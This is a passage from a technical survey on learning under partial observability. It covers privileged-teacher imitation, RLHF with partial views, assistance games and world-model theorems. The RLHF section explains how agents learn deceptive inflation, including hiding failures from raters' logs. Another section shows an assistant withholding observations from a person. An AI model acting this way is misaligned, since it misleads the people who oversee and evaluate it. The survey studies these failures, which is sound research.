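Weihs and colleagues combine imitation with learning from reward, and let the program decide how much of each to use in each situation. A second network sees what the learner sees and does nothing but imitate. If it predicts the teacher's action well, the learner can safely copy the teacher. If it doesn't, the teacher is probably using information the learner lacks. The weight on imitation is

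w = exp(−αd),

where d measures how far the second network's action probabilities are from the teacher's, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The rest of the weight goes to learning from reward.

When the learner is in front of the two doors and hasn't read the sign, the second network gives the teacher's choice a probability of 1/2, so d = log 2 and w = 2^(−α), which is 1/32 for α = 5. Once the learner has read the sign, the network can predict the teacher's choice exactly, and w rises to 1. The learner has to discover from the reward that reading the sign is useful, but it can then copy the teacher's choice of door.

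Their harder test has several doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code that the learner has to find by trial and error. One of the others gives 2, and each of the rest gives −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. With four doors, a learner that copies the teacher opens one of the last three at random and scores −2/3 on average. The adaptive method reached 1, the best possible score for a learner without the teacher's knowledge. Imitation alone scored −0.59 and learning from reward alone scored 0. Earlier combinations of the two reached −0.17 at best, because a learner that starts by imitating must first unlearn the habit of opening the wrong doors.

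Weihs and colleagues also trained agents to find their way through realistic simulated buildings. In one task the agent received the coordinates of its destination, and in the other it had to find a type of object. These are the success rates after full training:

| Training | Go to coordinates | Find an object |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Imitation only | 76.7% | 13.6% |
| Fixed mixture of the two | 78.2% | 19.8% |
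| Adaptive mixture | 88.2% | 29.9% |

On the second task, learning from reward alone ended slightly ahead, but the adaptive method learned faster. After a tenth of the training, its success rate was 22.7%, compared with 11.1% for reward alone. So a teacher that sees too much may speed up learning without improving the final result.

Warrington and colleagues change the expert instead. One of their two small grids, Tiger Door, resembles the example with two doors and a sign. The reward is −2 for each move, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting a hazard. The learner can detour to a button that shows where the hazard is. In the other grid, Frozen Lake, the hazard is a patch of weak ice that the learner can't see, so it should walk around the lake.

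| Average reward | Expert that sees everything | Copier | Best policy with the learner's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |

Their method alternates between training the learner to copy the expert and adjusting the expert to raise the learner's reward. So the expert learns to press the button even though it doesn't need to, because a learner that copies this behaviour does better. On both grids the learner reached the best reward possible with its view. It needed about as much practice as an agent that saw everything and learned from reward.

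They also tested a driving simulation in which a child runs out from behind a parked truck in half the trials. An expert that knows whether the child is there brakes only when necessary. A copier can't tell until it is too late, so it often hits the child. With the adjusted expert, the learner took longer to train than a plain copier but earned more reward and avoided collisions. The method requires a retrainable expert and a simulator that reveals the full state. Weihs and colleagues could not have used it in their tasks because the experts were fixed.

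Engineers can also use the hidden state to evaluate actions rather than choose them. In an asymmetric actor-critic method, the policy receives only the agent's observations, while a second network, the critic, receives the state during training and estimates the value of each action. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) describes this as a widely used way to train robots in simulation before moving them to the real world.

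The critic needs to know what the agent remembers as well as the state. Before and after the agent reads the sign, the prize is behind the same door and the agent may be standing in the same place. Only its memory has changed. A critic that sees the state alone has to give both situations the same value, so it can't tell that reading the sign helped. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) gives the critic both the state s and the agent's memory z, and rates an action by

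Q(s, z, a) − V(s, z),

which is how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour in that situation. The policy then learns to favour actions with a high rating. Once training ends, the robot no longer needs the critic or the hidden state.

### Predicting the future before acting

Some recent robot programs, called world-action models, first predict what will happen next, often as a video, and then infer which action leads to it. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that such a program doesn't overcome the limits of copying if it trains only on the same demonstrations, even though its method resembles planning.

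The proof takes one line. Let h be the observation history and y the predicted future. If the program has learned both steps perfectly, the probability that it takes action a is

Σ_y P(y | h) P(a | h, y) = P(a | h),

which is the probability that a direct copier takes it. In front of the two doors, the program imagines the demonstrator walking through the left door half the time and the right door the other half. It then carries out whichever action matches, and it earns 0.5.

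A planner with a world model must instead predict what would happen if it took a particular action. Demonstrations may not show this, either because the demonstrator never took the action, as with reading the sign, or because something the learner can't see influenced both the action and its result. For example, in the recordings, the demonstrator finds a prize whichever door it opens. This could be because only one door has a prize and the demonstrator knows which, or because both doors have prizes. A guess would succeed half the time in the first case and always in the second.

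Yu gives a small example of how the missing information can reduce a learner's reward. A demonstrator always takes action 0, which gives a reward of 1/2 in both of two environments. Action 1 gives 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, but the demonstrator never takes it, so the recordings from the two are identical. A learner that takes action 1 with probability p falls short of the best possible reward by (1 − p)/2 in the first environment and p/2 in the second. Any learner that has only the recordings therefore falls short by at least 1/4 in one of them. Both kinds of imitator always take action 0, so they fall short by 1/2 in the first environment. A learner that can try action 1 once finds out which environment it is in and can get the best possible reward from then on.

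These results assume unlimited data and perfect training. With limited data, predicting the future may still help a robot learn, for example by letting it also train on videos without recorded actions. The two kinds of imitator can also differ if the program always picks the most likely future instead of sampling one. A perfectly trained world-action model contains what a planner needs if the demonstrations include every action under consideration and nothing hidden affects both actions and results. But to plan, the program would have to compare actions by their consequences, which standard world-action models don't do.

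### When a person rates what they only partly see

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of trajectories and a program learns a reward from their choices. Companies use RLHF to train language models. A person who rates an AI agent may see only its final report or a log, while the agent has seen every file and web page it used.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this case with an agent that sees the full state and a person who sees only a sequence of observations o. The person has a belief B(τ | o), the probability they give to each trajectory τ that might have produced o. Their expected return for what they saw is

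V(o) = Σ_τ B(τ | o) G(τ),

where G(τ) is the discounted sum of rewards along τ. The person prefers o to o′ with probability σ(β[V(o) − V(o′)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β sets how consistently they choose. With β = 1 and a difference of 1, they choose the better-looking option 73% of the time.

Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgements about the trajectories themselves. With deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, it learns the return

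G_obs(τ) = V(o(τ)),

up to a constant, where o(τ) is what the person sees of τ. The agent then maximizes J_obs, the average of G_obs, instead of J, the average of G. In other words, it learns to make its trajectories look good. The same happens with direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on people's choices without learning a separate reward.

If the person knew exactly how the environment works and which policy the agent follows, and applied Bayes' rule perfectly, J and J_obs would be equal. Favourable and unfavourable errors would cancel out on average. But such a person would not need to watch the agent, because they could calculate the policy's value in advance.

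### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the person overestimates the return of trajectories under policy π, and E⁻(π) the average amount by which they underestimate it. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing π with a reference policy, usually the best one:

- Deceptive inflation means that E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than under the reference policy. The agent looks better partly because the person overestimates it more.
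- Overjustification means that E⁻ and J are both lower. The person underestimates the agent less, but the agent does worse.

The paper's example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. Spending fifteen minutes on last week's work would leave time to plan the next steps. If the student spends the whole hour describing last week's work, the adviser gets a more accurate picture of it, but the student gets less out of the meeting. Neither definition refers to intentions, so an agent can show deceptive inflation without planning to mislead.

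Lang and colleagues prove that if observations are deterministic and training selects a policy that is not truly optimal, while a truly optimal policy does not maximize J_obs, the selected policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the optimal one. The proof starts from the identity

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

The selected policy has a higher J_obs than the optimal one but a lower J. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be higher, so E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation. A fall in E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

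In one of their examples, an assistant has installed one software package and may try to install a second. The attempt succeeds half the time. A working package is worth 5, a failed attempt −1 and no attempt 0. The log shows only failures by default. A detailed setting adds successes, but the long log lowers the person's payoff by 1. Under the default setting, the person therefore sees the same log after a successful attempt as after no attempt. Let q be the probability the person assigns to success on seeing that log.

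| Plan | True value | Apparent value | With q = 0.9 | With q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't try | 0 | 5q | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, default log | 2 | 2.5q − 0.5 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Try, detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best plan is to attempt the task with the default log. But a trusting person, with q = 0.9, gives the assistant nearly full credit for doing nothing, so it learns not to attempt the task. This is deceptive inflation, because E⁺ rises from 0 to 4.5. It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because E⁻ falls from 0.25 to 0 while the true value falls from 2 to 0, even though the assistant does nothing to justify itself. A sceptical person, with q = 0.1, gets the detailed log, which is overjustification in the ordinary sense.

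The switch between the two comes at q = 0.3. No level of trust leads to the best plan, because 5q is always more than 2.5q − 0.5. The person's belief may be exactly right for an assistant that follows the best plan, in which case they should be certain of success whenever the log shows no failure. Training would then move the assistant away from the plan that made the belief correct.

Overestimation is not a failure in itself. Lang and colleagues give examples in which the evaluator overestimates the optimal policy, and others in which the evaluator underestimates a suboptimal one. Training can also encourage an agent to hide bad luck, or to give up reward to reveal good luck, even when it has no control over its luck.

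### What the ratings can determine

If the training program is given B, it can try to work backwards from the ratings to the true returns, and in the software example this works. The program can use the person's comparisons of logs with visible failures to calculate how much a failure subtracts from the return and how much the first package adds. This gives it the value of stopping after the first package. For q = 0.9, the person rates the ambiguous log 4.5 higher than stopping there, so a success with the default setting must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5. With this value, the program ranks the three plans correctly.

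This doesn't always work. Suppose the assistant can make the second attempt in two ways, one that leaves a record if it fails and one that doesn't. Both leave the same record if they succeed, so the person can't tell which method led to a success, and their ratings depend only on the average value of the two cases. If they think each method equally likely, a value of 10 for both fits every rating, but so do 0 for the method that records failures and 20 for the other. An assistant trained on the second pair of values would choose the method that leaves no record of failures.

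Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains unknown. A change D to the return function is invisible in the ratings if it averages to zero under the person's belief for every observation sequence:

Σ_τ B(τ | o) D(τ) = 0 for every o.

The change must also come from some reward on states, since a return is a sum of such rewards. The set of all changes that meet both conditions is called the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, unlimited ratings determine every return up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. In the software example, the first condition alone would leave one degree of freedom, and the second removes it.

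If there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred returns. But even a perfect model of the person can lead to a bad policy when there is ambiguity. In one of the paper's examples, some return functions that fit all the ratings lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of training on the software example and the one with unrecorded failures, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. In the second example, a success is worth 10, a recorded failure −5 and an unrecorded failure −6. The rater's suspicion is the probability they assign to an unrecorded failure when the second package doesn't appear in the log.

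| Example | Chance of success | Rater's belief | Standard RLHF | RLHF with a model of the rater's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default or detailed log | 0.5 | q = 0.9 | doesn't try | default log (best) |
| Default or detailed log | 0.5 | q = 0.1 | detailed log | default log (best) |
| Recorded or unrecorded failures | 0.5 | suspicion 0.5 | unrecorded method | unrecorded method |
| Recorded or unrecorded failures | 0.1 | suspicion 0.9 | recorded method | doesn't try (best) |

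In the last row, the attempt is so unlikely to work that the assistant should not make it. But a suspicious rater takes a silent log as a sign of an unrecorded failure and values it at −5.4. The rater values a recorded attempt at −3.5, so standard RLHF trains the assistant to make a nearly hopeless attempt to avoid suspicion. Modelling the rater's view led to the best policy in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the last of these successes to luck, because the ratings leave the same ambiguity as in the row above.

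These experiments confirm the theory in environments with a handful of states, but they give little evidence of how often the failures occur in practice. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 studies by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues as evidence that language models can learn to mislead raters who have little time or see only part of the models' work.

The remedy is hard to apply mainly because nobody knows a real person's B. People differ, and they don't form beliefs about every file on a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what a person expects about the features that matter to them. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a large AI model in place of the rater's beliefs. The representations don't have to match those beliefs exactly, but they must be rich enough to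 express them. The proposal is still preliminary.

Designers can also give the rater a better view. They might pay for a few ratings based on full observation and combine them with many cheap ones based on partial observation. Or the rater could ask the agent about what the log leaves out, which would help only if the answers were honest. When Lang and colleagues wrote, no one had found a reliable way to get an AI system to report what it knows.

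### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person acts in the same environment as an AI assistant, rather than judging what has already happened. The two share one reward, but only the person knows it, so the assistant has to learn the person's preferences from what they do. In a partially observable assistance game, each of them also sees only part of the state. The off-switch game in which a human and an AI system have different observations is a simple case.

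Emmons, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Russell (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person it helps would sometimes withhold an observation from them. One reason is that a person who thinks only about the immediate outcome may, with the observation, act in a way that reveals nothing about their preferences.

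Suppose a person prefers either fish or meat, with equal probability, and the assistant doesn't know which. Today the person chooses between a fish dish and a meat dish. The one they prefer is worth 1 and the other 0. One of the two, picked at random, also comes with a dessert worth 2. Afterwards the assistant orders food for the week, which is worth 10 if it matches the person's preference and 0 otherwise.

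| What happens today | Value today | Expected value of the week's food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person sees which dish has the dessert and takes it | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| The assistant withholds this, and the person takes the dish they prefer | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| The person sees the dessert, takes it, and tells the assistant what they prefer | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |

If the assistant can't ask which dish the person prefers, it does better for them by withholding the information, because their choice then shows their preference. The incentive to withhold disappears if the person can state their preference, or if they think ahead, since they can then signal it by choosing the dish they prefer even when they know where the dessert is.

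## 2025 and 2026: what success at many goals shows about an agent's model of the world

A planner works out a policy from a model of the environment and a goal, and an observer using inverse planning works out the goal from a model and a policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that the model can also be worked out from the goals and the policy. Anyone who knows an agent's policy for many goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities, provided that the agent does well enough at the right goals.

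The result bears on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an intelligent machine needs no internal model, because it can use the world itself as one. According to the theorem, a program can't be good at enough long tasks unless its choices contain the transition probabilities in some form. This applies even to programs trained with methods such as Q-learning, which seem to support Brooks's view because they store how good each action is and not where it leads.

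The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from every state to every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the state and doesn't choose its actions at random. For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. An optimal agent has δ = 0, and an agent with δ = 0.25 succeeds at least three quarters as often as an optimal one.

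### Either-or goals

In such an environment, many goals don't test what an agent knows. An agent that moves at random eventually reaches every state, so it achieves every goal of the form "eventually be in cell 5" without knowing anything. Richens and colleagues therefore use goals that make the agent choose between two alternatives, where the better choice depends on a single transition probability.

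Suppose the floor of the corridor is slippery in cell 2. A step east from there succeeds with probability P = 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, while all other moves always work. The keys don't matter here. The agent starts in cell 1 and can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

- It goes east on its first move, and at most k of its first ten tries at the slippery step succeed.
- It goes west on its first move, which leaves it in cell 1, and more than k of the ten tries succeed.

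In temporal logic, this goal is a long list of sequences joined by "or". The agent has no influence on how a try turns out, and it can always return to cell 2 for the next one. After the first move, its chance of success therefore depends only on k and P:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | west |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | west |
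| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | east |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | east |

A perfect agent goes west for every k up to 7 and east from k = 8 on. An observer who finds this switch point divides it by the number of tries and gets 8/10 = 0.8. The observer needs to see only the agent's first move for each k. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole table of transition probabilities.

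The method works because the agent switches at the median number of successes. With N tries, the median is never more than one away from the average, NP, so the choices of a perfect agent give P to within 1/N.

### The error bound

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. At k = 8, for example, going west succeeds with probability 0.376, just over 60% of the 0.624 for going east. An agent with δ = 0.4 may therefore still go west, and if it does, the estimate is 0.9.

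It can't be wrong by much more than that, because it may choose the worse alternative only if the two chances are fairly close. At a switch point far from the average, one of them would be tiny. Richens and colleagues make this precise with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random number falls far from its average. If P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

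Here n is the depth of the goal, the number of subgoals in the sequence. Each try adds two subgoals, reaching the right state to take the action and then getting the right outcome. The first move adds one more, so a goal with N tries has depth 2N + 1.

For a perfect agent with P = 0.5 and n = 51, which corresponds to 25 tries, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. This is loose, since a perfect agent's true error is at most 1/25 = 0.04, but the bound also applies to agents that often fail. If an agent succeeds only a quarter as often as a perfect one, the bound doubles to 0.2, and increasing the number of tries to 100 brings it back to 0.1. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if its failure rate stays below some fixed level for very long goals.

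### What the choices leave open

An agent that cares only about the next state needs no such model. Suppose that, within each state, all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal for this agent, whatever the transition probabilities are, so we can't infer anything about them from its choices. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a model only for goals with several steps.

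An agent also doesn't have to know about rare events. If a step fails once in 100 times, the chance of no failures in 25 tries is 0.78. A perfect agent therefore always bets on "at most k failures", even for k = 0, so the estimated probability of failure is zero. This is within the error bound, but the omission would be serious if the failure were a fall down the stairs.

Even exact transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives an example with a hidden coin toss. In one environment, the next state is 1 if the coin shows heads, whatever the agent does. In the other, action A works the same way, but action B leads to state 1 only if the coin shows tails. Both actions lead to state 1 half the time in both environments, so the transition probabilities are identical. But if the agent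 took A and reached state 1, B would also have led there in the first environment and would not have in the second.

"Contain" also has a narrow meaning in the theorem. The transition probabilities can be recovered from the policy, but the agent might not plan with them or store them in a recognisable form.

### An experiment with known models

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from random walks of different lengths, with ten agents for each length. A program then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using a simpler kind of either-or goal. These are some of the average errors:

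| Length of the random walk | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 steps | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The estimates still improved with longer training and, up to a point, with deeper goals. A low average failure rate may therefore be enough in practice.

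However, each agent learned an explicit model from its random walk and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, but doesn't test the more surprising claim that an agent trained without a model must acquire one. Beyond depth 50 the errors hardly fell, probably because the remaining errors came mostly from the agents' own models.

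### Agents that choose at random

Many trained agents choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these agents. The observer now takes the switch point to be where the agent's more frequent first move changes.

This requires a failure rate below 1/2. The chances of "at most k" and "more than k" add up to 1, so an agent that picks its first move by a fair coin toss and then completes the tries succeeds exactly half the time. Since no agent can do better than always succeeding, this agent's failure rate is never above 1/2, even though its choices reveal nothing about the world.

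For N tries, the new bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

With P = 0.5 and 25 tries, this is 0.18 for a perfect agent and 0.28 for δ = 0.4, compared with 0.10 and 0.13 for agents that don't randomise. For a perfect agent, the increase comes only from the proof method, because such an agent randomises only between equally good moves. For an imperfect agent, some of the increase is real, because the agent can hedge between the two alternatives instead of finding out which is better.

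### A corridor in the dark

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it can't see the state. Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds even if all states look alike.

Suppose the corridor is completely dark, the agent can't feel whether it has moved, and it has the same either-or goal as before. After its first move, it can simply go east or west at random forever. It will eventually try the slippery step ten times, without knowing when. Each try succeeds with probability 0.8, so its chances are the same as in the table. An agent that sees everything can't do better, so moving at random is optimal, and only the first move matters. To choose that move correctly for every k, the agent has to know P to within the same error as before.

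This proof needs an agent that can act at random. A memoryless agent with a fixed action for each observation may never reach the right state, as in the row of five cells where the agent saw only its distance to the goal.

Even an agent that sees nothing has to know its environment this well, because its goals are about the hidden state and it can achieve one without knowing that it has. It can't have learned P from its observations, which are always the same, so a designer would have to build this knowledge in or train the agent with rewards that depend on the hidden state. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent and doesn't explain how it became so.

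Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals are about observations. If all states look alike, nothing the agent does affects what it sees, so its best policy doesn't depend on P and an observer can't recover P from it.

The result might also fail if slow successes counted for less. In the corridor, an agent that sees where it is can finish ten tries in fewer than 20 steps on average, while an agent that moves at random needs about 100. With a time penalty, the value of each alternative would depend on how quickly the agent can return to cell 2, which depends on the rest of the corridor and on what the agent can see. The switch point would then no longer isolate P.

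### Goals with only two alternatives

An either-or goal can be stated in a few words but is very long when written out in full. A goal with 25 tries covers all 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sequences of successes and failures. An agent that can handle all goals of this size must be very general. Cifuentes shows that goals with just two sequences are enough, such as a goal of either "one failure" or "s successes in a row", where the first move again commits the agent to one of them.

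At P = 0.8, a single failure has probability 0.2. Seven successes in a row have probability 0.210 and eight have probability 0.168. A perfect agent therefore prefers seven successes to one failure, but prefers one failure to eight successes. From these two choices an observer can conclude that

(1 − P) ≤ P⁷ and (1 − P) ≥ P⁸,

which puts P between about 0.797 and 0.812. The method is much more precise here than counting successes in eight tries would be. In general, its error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, instead of 1/√n as in the original bound. Cifuentes proves this for agents that don't randomise, either perfect ones or ones with a failure rate below 1/2.

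But the general proof uses long runs that almost never occur. At P = 0.5, the chance of 25 successes in a row is about one in 34 million. An agent that ignores goals that depend on such runs loses practically nothing, so ordinary training would not teach it to choose well. Its failure rate on these goals could still be close to 1, because the rate is measured relative to the best possible chance of success.

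### Bets about future observations

Nayebi uses goals whose success the agent can observe. Each test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a question about what the agent will observe, such as "If I walk to cell 5, will I see a red key there?" The agent bets yes or no, carries out the actions and succeeds if the bet was right. Its regret is how far its chance of success falls below the best possible chance, as a fraction of that best chance. For example, if yes is right with probability 0.75, an agent that bets no succeeds with probability 0.25, so its regret is (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75 = 2/3. Nayebi requires only that regret be low on average over the tests, and the agent may randomize its bets.

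An agent with low average regret must usually know whether a probability is above or below 1/2, unless the probability is close to 1/2. But a single bet does not reveal the probability itself, because an agent bets yes whether it gives the red key a probability of 0.6 or 0.9.

Asking about many different events doesn't necessarily help. In an example by Nayebi, the environment starts in one of two hidden states that look alike. From the next step on, the agent sees only zeros if it started in the first state and only ones if it started in the second, whatever it does. Let r, the probability of zeros, be between 1/2 and 1. The answer to any question about future observations is yes for zeros only, for ones only, for both or for neither, so the probability of a yes is r, 1 − r, 1 or 0. Because r is above 1/2, the best bet is always the answer that is correct for zeros. We therefore can't tell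 from even a perfect agent's bets on all possible tests whether r is 0.6 or 0.9.

Nayebi solves this by letting the agent choose between betting that the event will happen and taking a lottery ticket that wins with probability λ. A perfect agent bets on the event as long as λ is below the event's probability p. The observer repeats the choice with K evenly spaced values of λ and estimates p as the share of choices in which the agent bets on the event. With the ten values 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, an agent that knows that p = 0.72 bets on the event seven times, so the estimate is 0.7.

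If the average regret over these choices is δ̄, the average squared error is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

For K = 10 and a perfect agent, the bound is 0.0025, or a typical error of 0.05. An average regret of only 0.01 raises it to 0.0225, or a typical error of 0.15. More lottery tickets would barely reduce this error, because nearly all of it comes from the agent's regret. With K = 1 and no regret, the bound is 1/4, so the estimate can be off by as much as 0.5.

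### Starting again

In the example with zeros and ones, each run shows only one of the two, so watching for longer doesn't help. Restarting helps if the environment returns to its starting point after each run and draws the hidden state again. About 60% of the runs then show zeros when r = 0.6, and about 90% when r = 0.9. A goal such as "zeros in at most k of 25 runs, or in more than k" reveals r in the same way as the slippery step.

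In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, a paper for ICML 2026, Goyal and Yadav extend the work of Richens and colleagues to hidden states. They show that any agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. The extension uses resets, which make it possible to reproduce an observation history and probe the agent repeatedly from there.

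Waiting for exactly the same history can take a very long time. If each of 20 steps gives one of two equally likely observations, a particular history comes up about once in a million restarts. Goyal and Yadav also accept histories that lead to nearly the same belief, which adds a small, bounded error but reduces the number of samples exponentially. The approach suits simulators and computer programs, which are easy to restart, but is harder to use with a robot in a house. It also requires the agent to be optimal, which is a much stronger assumption than Nayebi's, that the agent has low average regret.

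### What an agent has to remember

The classical theory of POMDPs shows that an agent can act optimally while remembering only its belief, but not that it needs anything like a belief. Nayebi proves that an agent must incur regret if its memory merges observation histories that it should keep distinct.

In the example of the two doors and the sign, suppose the sign is right only three times out of four. The agent reads the sign and turns back to the doors, which look the same whatever the sign read. The prize is behind the left door with probability 0.75 if the sign read "left" and 0.25 if it read "right". If the agent has forgotten which it read and is asked whether the prize is on the left, it says yes with the same probability q in both cases. Yes is a bad bet if the sign read "right", and no is a bad bet if it read "left", so the probabilities of a bad bet are q and 1 − q, which average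 1/2 for every q. A bad bet has a regret of 2/3, so the average regret is 1/3.

In general, call the margin γ if the event has a probability of at least 1/2 + γ after one history and at most 1/2 − γ after the other. If the agent merges histories that call for opposite bets with this margin in a share m of the tested combinations of pairs and bets, then

average regret ≥ m × 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

With γ = 0.25 and m = 0.3, the loss is at least 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. An agent with an average regret below 0.1 must therefore distinguish more of these histories. It may still merge histories that have the same best bets, such as two in which the red key is in cell 5 with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, unless a lottery ticket makes the difference matter.

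What an agent has to remember therefore depends on the tests. Suppose an agent has walked along the corridor, seen both keys and returned to cell 1. It will have to predict what it would find in each of cells 3 to 6. The number of memory states it needs for the 12 possible placements depends on the questions:

| The tests ask about | Memory states needed |
|---|---|
| the red key only | 4 |
| keys of either colour, without distinguishing them | 6 |
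| both of these | 12 |

Nayebi calls an agent minimal if it distinguishes only histories that require different confident bets. Two minimal agents that face the same tests, and whose regret approaches zero, must have the same memory up to relabelling. This result covers only histories that occur in the tests, and it assumes that whenever two histories differ in their confident bets, some test requires opposite confident bets for them. In the second row, one agent might number the six pairs of cells from 1 to 6 and another might use letters, but each number would correspond to exactly one letter.

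No such dictionary exists between the agents in the first two rows. Like the range-1 agent and the colour-blind agent earlier, each may know something the other doesn't.

Nayebi suggests that this result could help explain why different neural networks, and even networks and brains, often represent the same things in similar ways. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that agents are minimal. A neural network may store a great deal that it never needs, so two networks can have very different memories and still make the same bets.

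If the tests fall into several groups, an agent with low overall regret must remember what each group requires, though rare groups matter less. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but it doesn't require the agent to store each group's information separately. If the same question calls for opposite bets under different conditions, such as when a building is open and when it is closed, the agent must remember which condition applies. Nayebi compares this memory to emotions because it can influence behaviour across many tasks. The analogy is about function, and the theorem requires only that the information be somewhere in memory.

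### Agents that are good at some goals and bad at others

Most agents are much better at some tasks than at others, so a single failure rate for all goals describes them poorly. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a deterministic agent without memory is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, at which it does worse. For example, if shortfalls multiply, an agent that is 99% as good as possible at each subgoal is less than half as good as possible at a sequence of 69 of them. Such agents therefore have no fixed limit below 1 on their failure rate across goals of every length, but a bad agent reveals an accurate model of the world only if it has such a limit.

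Lu and colleagues instead examine one transition at a time. They use slightly different goals, in which the agent chooses between exactly r successes in N tries and exactly r + 1. The ratio of the two chances is

Pr(r + 1 successes) / Pr(r successes) = (N − r)/(r + 1) × P/(1 − P),

which is greater than 1 when P is greater than (r + 1)/(N + 1). As r increases, the thresholds are therefore evenly spaced, and a perfect agent's switch point puts P between two neighbouring ones. With 25 tries, the middle of that interval is at most 1/52, or about 0.02, from the true value. For imperfect agents, the bound has an additional term that grows with δ.

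Their program certifies a transition if the agent's choices are consistent with the true probability, so it needs that probability, or a good estimate of it, from a simulator or recorded data. It can show that an agent understands a particular part of a known environment, but it can't use the agent to discover an unknown environment.

The agent's choices can be misleading when it does badly at a goal. Lu and colleagues show that one can always construct a false model in which the agent would be doing well. An observer who assumes that the agent is competent might then mistake its errors for facts about the environment.

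In the experiments, ten agents learned from 4,000 random steps in a grid with 20 states. For 100 tries, the new bound on the error was 0.0067, compared with 0.053 for the bound by Richens and colleagues. The errors for certified transitions fell as the goals became longer, while those for uncertified transitions remained high. This difference is partly a result of how the program selects transitions, because it certifies only those for which the agent's choices fit the true value.

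Lu and colleagues used a maze with 625 cells to test what certification is useful for. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and a sheet of paper at uncertified ones. The agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to use the pen and paper. As in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the agent planned with an explicit model it had learned from random walks.

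### From theorems to real agents

Richens and colleagues hope that people will be able to extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans, even in an environment they don't understand. The main difficulty is establishing that the agent is competent enough. Its failure rate is measured relative to the best possible chance of success, which depends on the probability the observer wants to find. An observer who can watch the agent try the slippery step many times, and count how often it achieves its goals, can also count how often the step succeeds and estimate P directly.

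The number of questions grows quickly too. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. Finding each switch point among 25 tries takes about five questions if the observer halves the range each time, or about 10,000 questions in total. With 1,000 states and the same 5 actions, it would take about 25 million.

Real environments also contain irreversible actions. In the earlier river example, an agent that falls in never reaches the other side, so the assumption that every state is reachable from every other fails. An either-or goal with 25 jumps would be nearly impossible there. An agent may also know a transition probability but compare the two alternatives incorrectly, so its choices make it look more ignorant than it is.

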